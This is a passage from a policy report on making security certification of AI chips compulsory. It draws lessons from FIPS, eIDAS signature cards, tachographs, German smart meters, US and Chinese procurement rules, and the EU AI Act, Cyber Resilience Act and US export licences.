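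Much of the delay used to come from the queue for government review. In a conference presentation, Lawlor (2025) counted 243 modules in laboratories and 236 at the review stage on 24 September 2025, with an estimated 15 people to handle them. The review list had grown to 315 by 5 June 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026), perhaps because certificates under the previous standard were due to expire that September. It then fell to 201 by 6 September and 181 by 26 November.

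The wait for a review to begin fell even more sharply. The security engine of an Amazon data-centre card entered the process by May 2025 and waited at least 329 days, according to sec-certs records. Vera's controller waited 26 days in August and September 2026. Archer (2026) had already noticed shorter waits by May 2026, in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*.

The certificate numbers are a rough measure of the programme's output. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2026) dates number 5151 to 28 January 2026, and atsec dates number 5595 to 19 November. That is 444 certificates in 295 days, or about 550 a year. At that rate, the 181 modules under review in November are four months of work, and a few AI chips a year would hardly lengthen the queue.

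The laboratory stage can still be slow. Two of Marvell's security modules on the November list had been in testing since March 2024, though such delays can happen when a vendor needs time to fix its product. The FIPS figures are also little help in estimating how many laboratories could attack the root of trust in a leading AI chip, and nobody seems to publish a count. Such an attack requires rarer skills and equipment than testing a software library.

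Certifying a small security block and reusing it would help with the yearly releases. If the Heron and its successor had the same root of trust, the laboratory could reuse its review of the design code. It would have to repeat the physical attacks if the successor used a new manufacturing process, because the same logic would have a different layout and might leak secrets in different ways. AMD's record suggests that reuse saves work but that each product still needs its own certificate. AMD obtained separate certificates for the security coprocessors in two processor families, "Phoenix2" and "Granite Ridge", but received both on the same day, 13 November 2026.

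### What is missing

A protection profile for AI chips would be the most useful addition. It would have to treat the owner as a possible attacker, include physical access, and state whether the memory stacks and the links between chips fall inside the boundary. It could then require the chip to keep its keys secret, reject altered firmware, lock its test functions and report its state accurately. The smart-card profile is a good starting point for the keys, but it is less useful for a package that contains several pieces of silicon and exchanges data with thousands of others. S.O.L.I.D. could supply some of the requirements, but data-centre operators and their suppliers wrote it to protect operators, and a regulator may need requirements that guard against an operator.

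There is also no agreed integrity test for advanced manufacturing processes, and the main public experiment stopped at 28 nanometres. Common Criteria covers manufacturing mainly through factory visits, and EUCC has guidance on minimum site security. A visitor can find that a foundry leaves its design files unprotected, but not that someone has already swapped a cell. Laboratories would need to agree on which areas to image, how many chips to open and how many missed alterations are acceptable before their answers about the same Heron could be compared.

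Chip designers already show confidential designs to laboratories when they want a certificate, so access to trade secrets is a smaller problem for design audits than it first appears. An integrity audit is harder because it may also need process data from the foundry, which gains little from a certificate that belongs to its customer.

Finding reviewers with no stake in the result is harder still, because the vendor normally chooses and pays the laboratory in all these schemes. Common Criteria and FIPS compensate by having a separate body review the laboratory's work. S.A.F.E. relies more on reputation. The Open Compute Project designates reviewers after they assess themselves, and the vendor commissions each review.

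Accredited inspectors are not always independent. *Scope of Accreditation to ISO/IEC 17020:2012* (2025), from the American accreditation organisation ANAB, lists Nvidia as an accredited inspection body for checking hardware against the functional safety requirements of Nvidia's own car platform. ANAB classes Nvidia as a "second party" body rather than an independent one. This accreditation wouldn't allow Nvidia to certify the security of an AI chip, but a law requiring only "an accredited inspector" could allow audits by a company with an interest in the outcome.

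Foreign buyers may want a different laboratory. More than 30 countries recognise one another's Common Criteria certificates, though generally only at the lower assurance levels, and China is not among them. Even a laboratory that everyone trusted would depend on very few customers. If it failed the Heron, it might lose the contract for the designer's next chip, and only a handful of other companies could offer it similar work.

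## Which other laws already make a chip certificate compulsory?

The EU requires certified hardware for its highest grade of electronic signature and for the tachographs in lorries. Germany requires it for smart electricity meters, American agencies must use certified encryption, and Chinese government offices must buy computers with approved processors. Lawmakers who want to cite a chip certificate can copy wording from these laws. China's evaluators have also covered AI chips since May 2026, but the purchasing rules that make their approval compulsory mention only central processors and operating systems.

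Writing the clause that required a certificate was usually easier than putting it into practice. Several deadlines came before certified products were available, a German court suspended one scheme, and laboratories approved a chip whose secret keys outsiders could calculate.

### Signature devices in the EU

A "qualified" electronic signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. To make one, a person needs a certified device that holds a secret signing key. The *FAQ* of RTR, the Austrian telecoms regulator, explains that the main aim is to give only the signatory access to the key, which is why the device is often a smart card.

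The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 910/2014* (2014), usually called eIDAS, sets requirements for signature devices in Annex II. For example, nobody should be able to work out the signing key from other information. Article 30 requires bodies designated by the member states to certify that a device meets the annex. It leaves the choice of technical standards to the European Commission, whose *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/650* (2016) lists Common Criteria and a set of protection profiles for these devices. A laboratory evaluates the device against a profile, and the designated body issues the certificate.

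People may still use a device without a certificate. Its signatures don't count as qualified, so they aren't automatically equivalent to handwritten ones, but a court can't reject them for that reason alone. This mild penalty probably made the requirement easier to introduce, because no existing business had to stop.

Article 30 also lets a designated body use a different evaluation process if it offers comparable security and the body notifies the Commission, but only when no listed standard exists or an evaluation under one is still in progress. This exception was needed from the start. *Assessment of Standards related to eIDAS* (2018), a study by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reports that no suitable standards existed in 2016 for signing devices that a service provider runs on its customers' behalf. ENISA's later guidance, *Security Evaluation and Certification of Qualified Electronic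 Signature/Seal Creation Devices* (2025), still does not cover those devices.

A law on AI chips could use the same approach, since no standard for a whole AI chip exists either. But "comparable" security may mean little when there is nothing to compare it with, and two countries might accept very different evaluations of the Heron.

The Commission's list has also become outdated, since it named the 2008 and 2009 editions of Common Criteria and the international standards body ISO published a new edition in 2022. Brexit made the problem slightly worse. The British version of Article 30, *Certification of qualified electronic signature creation devices*, refers to the 2016 decision by name, so a new list from the Commission would not change British law.

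### The flaw in Infineon's certified chips

In October 2017, Nemec, Sys and colleagues published an attack on RSA keys generated by a software library in Infineon's security chips. RSA is a signature method that is secure only if nobody can find the two large prime numbers whose product forms the public key. Chips with this library had passed Common Criteria evaluations at EAL5+, and some products that used the chips had FIPS certificates.

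The library saved time by building each prime to a pattern:

p = k × M + (65537^a mod M)

Here k and a are random, but M is a fixed number that anyone can calculate. For a 2,048-bit key, M is the product of the first 126 primes. Each prime in such a key has 1,024 bits, and M takes up about 971 of them, which leaves only 53 for k. The other random number, a, also has far fewer possible values than a secure key needs. The researchers estimated that finding the primes would take at most about 140 years on one processor core, or a few weeks on a few thousand cores. They estimated that renting the computers would cost $20,000 to $40,000.

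An attacker needed only the public key, not the card. The pattern that made the attack possible also lets a short program recognise an affected public key almost instantly. A laboratory that thought to look for this pattern could have caught the flaw by examining a handful of public keys. The library had been in use since at least 2012.

Estonia had issued about 760,000 identity cards with the flaw. Infineon learned of it in February 2017, but the researchers' warning reached the Estonian authorities only on 30 August. On 3 November the government suspended the affected cards' digital certificates, the files that link each person to a public key. Cardholders could restore them by updating their cards, often over the internet. The update switched the cards to elliptic-curve keys, and Estonia would have had to replace the cards if the chips had not already supported these keys.

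At the time, eIDAS set no timetable for rechecking certified devices, and the right fixes took seven years. The 2024 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *eIDAS Regulation* (2024), limits a certificate to five years and requires a vulnerability assessment every two years. If the assessment finds a weakness and nobody fixes it, the designated body must cancel the certificate. Rules published on EUR-Lex in 2025 also require member states to tell the Commission which devices have certificates and which have lost them.

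Regular checks can still miss flaws. In 2024 Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab showed that Infineon chips leaked elliptic-curve keys through faint electromagnetic signals. The leak had gone undetected for 14 years, through about 80 evaluations at the highest levels. An attacker needs to have the chip in a laboratory, which protects most cardholders from strangers but would not protect a regulator from the company that owns the Herons, since that company already has the chips.

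### Tachographs, where the owner may be the cheat

A tachograph records how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel. It is the best precedent for an AI chip that must report accurately on its owner, because drivers and hauliers sometimes want to falsify the record and the device sits in their own cab.

Under Regulation (EU) No 165/2014, a manufacturer needs type approval from a national authority before it can sell a tachograph. The authority can't grant approval without three certificates, which cover security, function and compatibility with other makers' equipment. The detailed rules are in a 2016 Commission regulation, and one of its appendices cites Common Criteria protection profiles for the main unit, the motion sensor and the driver's card. A laboratory evaluates each part, a recognised certification body issues the security certificate, and the Commission's own laboratory tests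 whether the parts work with other equipment.

Lacking a certificate has much harsher consequences for tachographs than for signature cards. Nobody may install a tachograph that lacks type approval, and most heavy lorries can't legally operate without a tachograph, so a shortage of certified devices could have stopped sales of new lorries. Digital tachographs were supposed to become compulsory in new vehicles in August 2004, but manufacturers couldn't supply enough approved equipment, and the EU moved the date to May 2006.

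The same thing nearly happened in 2023. A new generation of tachographs had to use authenticated signals from Europe's Galileo satellites, but the signals weren't ready. Three months before the August deadline, the Commission allowed a transitional model that could work without them.

The original 2002 specification also required evaluation under ITSEC, a European scheme that Common Criteria was already replacing. In 2003, certification bodies solved this by agreeing on Common Criteria requirements that they would treat as equivalent. This worked because the bodies knew one another and wanted the same result. A company that had failed the Common Criteria evaluation might have had a good argument in court that the law required an ITSEC evaluation instead.

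Cheats also got around the certified sensor with a strong magnet, which could make a moving lorry look parked. The tachograph would then store a false reading even though its cryptography was intact. A 2009 amendment required newer units to compare the sensor's reading with an independent source of motion data. An AI chip could have the same weakness. If the Heron's root of trust signs a count of operations that it receives from a circuit elsewhere on the chip, the signature can be valid even when the count is wrong.

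The 2014 tachograph regulation deals with weaknesses found after certification better than the original eIDAS did. Article 20 requires security tests at least every two years, including tests by the certification body to confirm that known weaknesses can't be exploited. If the body finds an exploitable weakness in a device already on sale, the authority that approved the device must make sure someone deals with it, and can withdraw the approval if necessary. Workshops also inspect each installed tachograph every two years and check its seals. AI chips have no equivalent inspection, so a law would have to rely more on the Heron's certificate.

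### Germany's smart meters and the court in Münster

A smart-meter gateway collects readings from a building's electricity meter and sends them to the companies entitled to see them. Germany's Metering Point Operation Act of 2016 requires every gateway to have a Common Criteria certificate from the BSI, the federal cybersecurity agency. An annex to the Act names the protection profiles and the BSI's technical guidelines. Manufacturers must follow the current versions, so the BSI can update a guideline without parliament amending the Act. The gateway must also contain a separate security chip, with its own protection profile, to hold the cryptographic keys.

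Grid companies have a legal duty to install smart meters, and an uncertified gateway doesn't count towards it. The Act originally delayed the duty until three independent manufacturers had certified products, so that the first wouldn't have a monopoly. Parliament had expected installation to begin in 2017, but the first certificate came in December 2018 and the third a year later. The BSI declared the market ready in early 2020.

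In March 2021 the Higher Administrative Court in Münster suspended that declaration. An Aachen company that sold other metering systems had brought the case. The court found in a preliminary ruling that the certified gateways lacked functions the Act required for working with other equipment. The BSI had changed its guideline so that gateways could pass without those functions, and the court held that the BSI had not followed the proper procedure.

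Every certificate may have been accurate, since each gateway had passed the evaluation that the BSI set, but the guideline had come to require less than the statute did. Citing a standard "in its current version" keeps the reference up to date, but it risks letting the agency that edits the standard change what the law requires.

Parliament amended the Act that summer to protect gateways that companies had already installed. The BSI withdrew its declaration in May 2022, and a new law in May 2023 abolished the three-manufacturer test. A similar test for AI chips might delay a requirement for years because so few companies design them, but without one Nvidia might for a time be the only company that could legally sell to the customers covered.

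### Encryption in American agencies

The American rule on encryption places the duty on the user. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act and a related provision on government computing, the Secretary of Commerce makes NIST's standards binding on civilian agencies. These include FIPS 140-3, the standard for cryptographic modules, which takes most of its technical content from the 2012 edition of an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790. To comply, a module must pass a laboratory test and receive a certificate from the joint American and Canadian programme.

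A company may sell an uncertified module to anyone other than a federal agency, and often to an agency too if the agency doesn't need to encrypt anything with it. But NIST treats data protected by an uncertified module as unencrypted, so an agency that has to encrypt its data would break the rules by using one. Individual agencies could once waive such standards, but Congress removed that power in 2002.

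Certified products have failed here as well. In January 2010 the German firm SySS broke into encrypted USB sticks from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had FIPS certificates at Level 2. The flaw was in a program on the user's computer, not in the encryption. The program checked the password and then sent the stick the same unlocking signal every time, so SySS could unlock the stick by sending that signal itself. The manufacturers had to recall or update the sticks. A certified root of trust in the Heron could fail in the same way if it acted on commands from an uncertified driver.

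Security updates cause a more routine problem. An agency may have to choose between installing an urgent fix that has no certificate yet and keeping a certified version with a known flaw. In January 2025 FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, adopted a policy that gives providers more room to use patched versions of certified modules. That seems clearly better than the strict reading, and a law on AI chips would need a similar exception because their firmware changes often.

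The programme also retires old standards gradually. Certificates under FIPS 140-2, the previous version, were due to move to a "historical" list in September 2026. Agencies may keep modules on that list in existing systems if they accept the risk, but shouldn't choose them for new ones.

### A mandate without a finished standard

Congress tried a much broader requirement in the defence act for 2020. Section 224, *Requiring Defense Microelectronics Products and Services Meet Trusted Supply Chain and Operational Security Standards*, requires "each microelectronics product or service" that the Defense Department buys from 1 January 2023 to meet the applicable standards. That wording would cover an AI chip.

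The standards didn't exist, so the act required the department to establish them by 1 January 2021. The law firm Wiley's summary, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2020 Includes New Acquisition Programs*, lists what they had to cover, including where a chip is made, who owns the company, who works there, who has access during design and manufacture, and how reliable the supply chain is. Most of these requirements concern companies and factories, so a Heron could meet all of them and still contain the forgotten test command.

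The standards were due on 1 January 2021, and the department missed that deadline by more than a year and a half. In July 2022 two of its staff were still explaining the requirement to a standards workshop, in Rink and Lin's *Microelectronics Standards for DoD FY20 NDAA Section 224*. NDIA's *Brief on Section 224 Efforts* (2022), an announcement from a defence industry association, shows that the department was still working on drafts that August, five months before every purchase was supposed to comply. Congress had also added to the department's work with a provision on circuit boards, which became law on the day the standards were due. A legal note on CustomsMobile records that this provision includes another instruction to apply section 224's requirements.

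ANSI, which coordinates American standards, partly explains why this was hard. The supply chain crosses many companies and countries, and the task gets harder when the department buys ordinary commercial products. A customer that buys a small share of a chip's output can't easily dictate who may enter the foundry.

Section 224 doesn't name a laboratory or a certificate, and there is no sign that the department stopped buying commercial chips in January 2023. The department does have an older scheme that accredits "trusted" suppliers of chips made specially for military use. That accreditation covers a supplier and its processes. It wouldn't normally apply to an off-the-shelf Heron, and it is no substitute for examining one. In 2022 the National Security Agency also began publishing guidance on levels of assurance for programmable chips. The guidance helps engineers, but it doesn't give a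 purchasing officer a certificate to ask for.

The Chip Security Act risks a similar failure, because it would also set a compliance date before anyone has decided what compliance involves. Section 224 was more ambitious, covering everything from AI processors to the cheapest component on a circuit board.

### China's list now includes AI chips

China's requirement works through government purchasing. The finance and industry ministries (财政部、工业和信息化部) set it out for desktop computers in *关于印发《台式计算机政府采购需求标准（2023年版）》的通知* (2023). Party and government bodies from township level upwards, and the public institutions that support them, must require a processor and operating system that meet the national "security and reliability" evaluation. Other public buyers may leave this out. The ministries' notice on general-purpose servers contains an identical clause.

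Two state bodies, the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center and a national centre for protecting secrets, carry out the evaluation and publish lists of products that passed. Each result is valid for three years. A bidder only has to promise in writing that its computers meet the requirements. The buyer is not allowed to test the computers or demand a test report during bidding, but it can hire a qualified laboratory to test them on delivery, and must take action against the supplier if they do not meet the requirements. This keeps the cost of bidding low, and the buyer can still look up the processor on the public list.

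Chinese central government agencies can still buy computers with uncertified foreign processors. *中央国家机关台式计算机批量集中采购配置标准* (2024), the central government's list of standard desktop computers, has six configurations with Chinese processors and a seventh with an Intel or AMD processor. Agencies that want the seventh must follow additional management rules. All seven have a price limit of 5,000 yuan.

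The evaluation covered AI chips for the first time on 26 May 2026, according to the official statement summarised in MLex's *Huawei, Alibaba AI chips clear China security assessment* (2026). DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) lists nine chips from seven Chinese designers, all at Level I. Li (2026), in *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*, notes that Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu's chip company Kunlunxin were missing from the list. Companies choose whether to submit a product, according to a source cited in Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* (2026), so the three companies' absence doesn't mean their chips failed.

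Another list was out by 21 September, when the processor company Zhaoxin announced that one of its server processors was on it (兆芯, 2026). That list put Huawei's Ascend 950 at Level II and Kunlunxin's M100 at Level I, according to *从安全可靠测评名单，看国产处理器真实水位* (陶然, 2026). Three general-purpose processors reached Level III, the highest grade, but no AI chip did.

It is less clear whether a government buyer must choose an AI chip from the list. The notices on desktops and servers make the evaluation compulsory for processors and operating systems, so a server with an approved central processor and an unapproved AI chip would satisfy their wording. Tom's Hardware describes the list as a de facto purchasing catalogue for government agencies and central state-owned companies. That is probably how buyers will treat it, but they have no legal duty to do so. The ministries could create one by adding two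 words to the server notice.

The evaluation also seems to concern a chip's origin as much as its security. At Level III, according to 陶然, it covers whether the key stages of design and production take place in China, who owns the intellectual property, whether supplies will continue, which risks the company has disclosed and how it maintains the product. An American Heron would probably fail, even if its circuits were flawless. The published lists give each product's level, but not the tests it passed or the flaws the evaluators found, so a foreign regulator couldn't use them as evidence that an Ascend chip keeps its keys safe. Chips on the May list had to pass version 3.0 of the requirements, but the account of the September list refers to version 4.0, so Level I may not mean quite the same thing on both lists.

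### What made compulsory certification workable

Where certificates rest on a published security standard, the certified part usually has a narrow function. A signature card has to keep a key secret and use it only for the cardholder. A German gateway does more, but it keeps its keys on a separate chip. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers nearly all digital products, but it lets most manufacturers assess their own products. China's evaluators approve whole processors, which is easier if much of the evaluation concerns where a company designs and makes them.

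| Condition | Evidence from the existing laws | Do AI chips meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow function | Signature cards and the gateway's security chip have few tasks to test | The root of trust does; the whole chip doesn't |
| A stable product | Tachographs and gateways stay on sale for years | No; new chips appear about once a year, and firmware changes more often |
| A standard that exists before the deadline | Section 224 had a date but no standard | For cryptography only |
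| Enough certified suppliers | Tachographs and gateways both arrived late | Doubtful, with so few designers |
| Someone who checks for the certificate | Vehicle authorities, grid companies and purchasing officers all do | Yes for exports, because the licence is a natural checkpoint |
| Checks after certification | The EU added them for signature devices after the Infineon flaw | Not under the current export rule |
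| A way to repair a certified product | Estonia updated cards over the internet | For firmware, but not for circuits |

For AI chips, the most suitable place to require a certificate is the export licence. American exporters to China already need one from a laboratory, so a lawmaker would be adding a requirement to an existing check.

Instability is harder to deal with, because a tachograph maker can spend two years on certification and then sell the product for many more years, but the Heron's designer can't. Reusing one certified root of trust across chip generations would make an AI chip much more like the products for which this kind of law has worked.

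Repair usually gets too little attention in proposals for hardware safeguards. If researchers found a flaw like Infineon's in the Heron, and the fault lay in keys fused into the silicon, the owner would have to replace all 4,000 chips. Estonia avoided a mass replacement because its cards happened to support another type of key. A lawmaker could plan for this by requiring a certified root of trust to support two unrelated signature methods and a secure way to switch between them.

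## Which existing and draft provisions could carry a chip audit?

Regulators could require an audit of an AI chip under several existing provisions, although none mentions chip audits. The quickest routes are American export licences and government contracts. In the EU, the AI Act places its duties on companies that build AI systems and models, so it could require a chip audit only indirectly. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to the chip itself. None of the responsible authorities appears to have announced a plan to require such an audit.

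### Standards and certificates under the AI Act

Article 40 of the AI Act creates a presumption of conformity, which means that regulators take a system or model that follows a harmonised standard to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission requests harmonised standards from the European standards bodies and then lists them in the EU's Official Journal. A cybersecurity standard could require a provider that relies on confidential computing to use chips with a Common Criteria certificate. The provider would then ask its cloud company for certified Herons, and the cloud company would ask the designer.

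The standards bodies would have to write that clause, and the Commission would decide whether to list the standard. This process is slow, and the bodies have already missed the original April 2025 deadline for the high-risk AI standards that the Commission requested in May 2023. A provider can also prove compliance without following a harmonised standard. The industry experts on a standards committee have little reason to add a requirement that hardly any chip can meet.

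Article 41 lets the Commission write the technical rules itself, as "common specifications", if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. A committee of member states votes on the draft. A provider that departs from the specifications must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so a clause on certified chips would have some force. But the Commission may use this power only to fill a gap, and must repeal the specifications once it lists a harmonised standard on the same subject.

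Article 42 looks more promising because it mentions cybersecurity certificates. A high-risk AI system with a certificate from an EU scheme is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15, as far as the certificate covers them. According to Digital Watch's *EU revises Cybersecurity Act to streamline certification*, the EU has formally adopted only one such scheme since 2019, EUCC, which is based on Common Criteria.

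The presumption requires a certificate for the AI system, not the chip. Suppose a company sells employers a server that ranks job applicants and contains a Heron chip. If the Heron has an EUCC certificate, the company can use it as evidence, but the certificate doesn't cover the ranking software or the rest of the server. The presumption also applies only to high-risk systems, so it doesn't cover the large general-purpose models under Article 55, whose developers use far more AI chips.

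### Revising the Code of Practice

Changing the Code of Practice for general-purpose models would be easier. Article 56 of the AI Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate reviews of such codes, particularly as new standards emerge, but sets no timetable. A revision could amend the Code's measure on confidential computing to require that an independent laboratory has tested the hardware's resistance to attack.

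Independent experts wrote the original Code in about ten months, from autumn 2024 to July 2025, so a narrow revision might take less than a year. The Commission and the member states' AI Board would then assess whether the new text was adequate. The Act also lets the Commission give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but that wouldn't make the code compulsory.

The main limit is that developers don't have to sign. Meta refused to sign the original, and a company that disliked the new measure could leave or explain why it had chosen an alternative. Even so, a few large developers might persuade a chip designer to get a certificate by asking for certified chips, since they are among its biggest customers.

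### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires of a chip

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It covers components sold separately, so the Heron's designer would have to comply if it sold the chip there. Most of the duties apply from 11 December 2027. A chip designed earlier isn't exempt, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Commission's July 2026 guidance. But the designer may not need to redesign it if a risk assessment shows that the existing protections are good enough.

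Under Annex I, products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. They must also keep out unauthorised users, limit the ways an attacker could get in and allow security updates. Manufacturers must test their products regularly and normally support them for at least five years. Annex I therefore sets security requirements for AI chips, which the AI Act does not. It doesn't require a root of trust, though some of its requirements might be hard to meet without one.

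The Act protects the chip's owner, which makes it awkward for AI governance. A product must guard its programs and settings against changes "not authorised by the user", and the user must be able to opt out of the logging of internal activity. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, but the definition covers only attacks "without permission of the system owner". If the cloud company used the forgotten test command to copy the keys from its own Herons and fake their location reports, the designer would probably not have to report it.

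The Act also covers only products that someone supplies on the EU market, so it doesn't cover Herons that go straight from Taiwan to Malaysia. It may not cover AI chips that a company makes only for its own data centres either, because the company arguably doesn't supply them to anyone.

Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration shows the necessary level of protection. The recruitment server is an example. Its manufacturer has to exercise due diligence over components from other companies, and an audit report on the Heron would be useful evidence of this diligence.

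But Article 12 doesn't require such a report. The AI Act's conformity procedure normally applies, so the provider of a recruitment system assesses it itself. The exception is for products in the stricter classes of the Cyber Resilience Act, which must still go through that act's procedure for cybersecurity where the AI Act would allow self-assessment. For the recruitment server, duties under the two acts will start nine days apart, in December 2027.

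### Which class would an AI chip fall into?

The class determines who checks the product. An outside checker under the Act is called a notified body. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) describes each category, partly using AVA_VAN, the Common Criteria scale from 1 to 5 for resistance to attack.

| Class | Relevant products | Who checks | Would an AI chip belong? |
|---|---|---|---|
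| Default | Anything not listed | The manufacturer | Possibly the Heron |
| Important, Class I | Microprocessors, microcontrollers and custom circuits with security functions | The manufacturer if it fully applies a listed standard or suitable certification scheme; otherwise a notified body | Arguably, especially with confidential computing |
| Important, Class II | Tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers, designed for AVA_VAN 2 or 3 | A notified body or a European certification scheme | Probably not |
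| Critical | Secure elements, smart-meter gateways and devices in protective enclosures | A notified body or a European certification scheme; the Commission can make a certificate compulsory | Not in its present form |

The Commission's descriptions don't name AI chips or GPUs. They say a microprocessor carries out "central processing functions", which poorly describes a chip that receives its work from a server's main processor. The category for application-specific integrated circuits, or ASICs, fits better. It covers circuits "fully or partially custom-designed" for a particular function or application. Google's AI chips seem to fit this category, since Google designed them for neural networks. A GPU that customers also use for graphics and scientific computing fits less clearly.

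The chip must also have security functions that help protect something beyond itself. The H100's confidential computing probably qualifies, because it protects the customer's model and data. The Heron's start-up checks protect only its own firmware, so its designer could argue for the default class. However, the Commission gives a "secure boot chain" as an example of a relevant function, which supports Class I.

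AMD expects its "processors and FPGAs with security-features" to be in Class I. (FPGAs are chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture.) AMD's data-centre GPUs are processors in the ordinary sense, but the company doesn't name them. Leading AI chips most likely belong in Class I, though the Commission could settle the question with one sentence of guidance. According to Orrick, the Commission may publish more guidance on how the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act fit together.

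Class II includes tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers but, oddly, not tamper-resistant ASICs. If AI chips count as ASICs, a designer could make the Heron much harder to attack without moving it into a class that always requires an outside check.

Even a Class I product may not need an outside audit, because a manufacturer that fully applies a listed standard can assess itself. The European Commission's *Annexes for the CRA standardisation request* set a deadline of 30 October 2026 for the processor standards. One of them, CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for microprocessors and microcontrollers with security-related functionalities* (2026), is still a draft and is forecast to be published on 10 February 2027. If the Commission hasn't listed a suitable standard by December 2027, manufacturers of Class I products will generally need a notified body or a certificate, so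 delays could lead to more outside audits.

The draft covers secure start-up, updates, key storage and proof of the chip's identity, and includes tests of resistance to attack. But it applies only to products that claim AVA_VAN level 1 or no level. At level 1, evaluators mainly look for publicly known weaknesses, so they would probably miss the Heron's test command. The draft's technical requirements also don't include comparing a finished chip with its layout. An AI chip in the ASIC category would need a different standard anyway.

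CENELEC's *Cybersecurity requirements for tamper-resistant microprocessors and microcontrollers* (2026) has the same forecast date. It would be the more useful model for a regulator concerned about physical attacks.

The European Commission requested standards for the Cyber Resilience Act in February 2025, and the first came out on 18 November 2026, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. That standard sets general principles for all kinds of product. More than 30 standards are in preparation.

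### How the EU could make a certificate compulsory

The most direct power in EU law is in Article 8 of the Cyber Resilience Act, which lets the Commission require products in the critical class to have a European cybersecurity certificate at the "substantial" level or higher. The Commission would do this through a delegated act, a type of regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council (the member states' governments) objects. A suitable certification scheme must already be available, and the Commission must assess the effect on the market and whether member states have enough capacity to run the scheme.

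The critical list includes secure elements but not AI chips. The Commission's description allows a secure element to sit inside a larger chip, but a product's class depends on the core function of the whole product. In the Commission's example, a news app that contains a browser doesn't become a browser. A Heron with a certified secure element would therefore still be an AI chip. A root of trust sold as a separate part, like the Microchip controller in some Nvidia systems, would need its own assessment, and its class would depend on how resistant to attack it was designed to be.

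The category "hardware devices with security boxes" might one day cover an AI chip. It includes products that securely process sensitive data and have several components in an enclosure that detects or resists tampering. The Commission gives tachographs as one example. A FlexHEG would match much of this description because its AI chip and guarantee processor sit in a sealed enclosure. Its designer could object that its core function is still computing, but that would be harder to argue if the chip were sold specifically for its verifiable guarantees.

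The Commission can also add a category to the critical list. To add AI chips, it would have to show that essential organisations depend critically on them, or that attacks on the chips could seriously disrupt important supply chains. Large cloud companies are essential organisations under EU cybersecurity law, and some now depend heavily on these chips, so the first argument is plausible. The argument would have to be about cybersecurity, though, and wanting to count training operations or stop smuggling wouldn't meet either test.

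Suppose the Commission started in January 2027 and took a year to assess the market, consult and adopt the necessary acts. Parliament and the Council would then have two months to object, which they could extend by another two. The minimum transition is normally six months, so without that extension certificates could become compulsory around September 2028. A year of preparation is optimistic, and laboratories would still need time to evaluate the chips.

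European authorities may be able to examine the inside of a chip without a certificate. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, national authorities can buy products, even under a false identity, and reverse-engineer them to look for breaches. From December 2027 they can use that power to enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. They can also demand internal documents needed to assess a product's design and production. An authority could therefore buy ten Heron chips, request the relevant documents and hire a laboratory to examine the root of trust.

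This is close to a regulator's audit, and it needs no new law. The authority would still have to be looking for a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act. It would also need money and specialists, and finding no problems in ten chips would prove little about the others.

### Would the new Cybersecurity Act help?

In January 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2019 Cybersecurity Act, the law behind EUCC. Certificates under the new framework would remain voluntary, according to W.Media's *European Commission proposes new cybersecurity package to strengthen ICT supply chains* (2026). Digital Watch reports that they could also cover a company's overall risk management. This would have a drawback for AI chips, because a designer might get a certificate for its management procedures without having a chip examined.

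The supply-chain part of the proposal has more force. TechInformed's *EU Cybersecurity Act revamp aims to phase out high risk suppliers* quotes the Commission's aim of countering "undue foreign interference and critical dependencies". The original text would have let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity risks. Member states reportedly dropped that idea in early December because they feared economic retaliation from China (Kitson, 2026, *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*). Regulators would focus on individual companies instead and could still ban or remove dangerous equipment.

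This power concerns who supplies the hardware. It could keep a Huawei AI chip out of a power company's data centre without anyone examining the chip, yet allow an American Heron with the forgotten test command. An audit might help a supplier argue that its products are safe, but it couldn't show that a foreign government has no influence over the company.

Parliament and the Council still need to agree on the proposal. An April roadmap made it a priority (Council of the European Union, 2026), and Parliament's lead lawmaker, Markéta Gregorová, wants stronger certification (Tar, 2026, *Supply chains, certification key to EU cyber law overhaul, lead lawmaker says*). Adoption in 2027 is possible, but a new certification scheme would take longer, since the EU took more than four years to adopt EUCC after passing the 2019 Act.

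EUCC already covers integrated circuits, so supporters of chip audits could start writing a protection profile for AI chips now. The European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2* confirms that the new law would repeal the 2019 regulation. The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act both cite that regulation by number, so the new law would have to redirect those references.

### Conditions on American export licences

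The quickest way to require a chip audit under American law is to make it a condition of a single export licence. The Export Control Reform Act gives the Commerce Department broad power over licensing, and its Bureau of Industry and Security can attach conditions when it approves a shipment. For example, it could approve the 4,000 Herons for Malaysia provided that an independent laboratory first confirms that they reject altered firmware. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review applications, but Congress wouldn't have to pass a new law.

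The November 2026 rule widened this opening by extending the licence requirement to Malaysia and four other countries. The Bureau has reportedly imposed strict conditions already, such as requiring Chinese buyers to keep most of their H200s outside mainland China.

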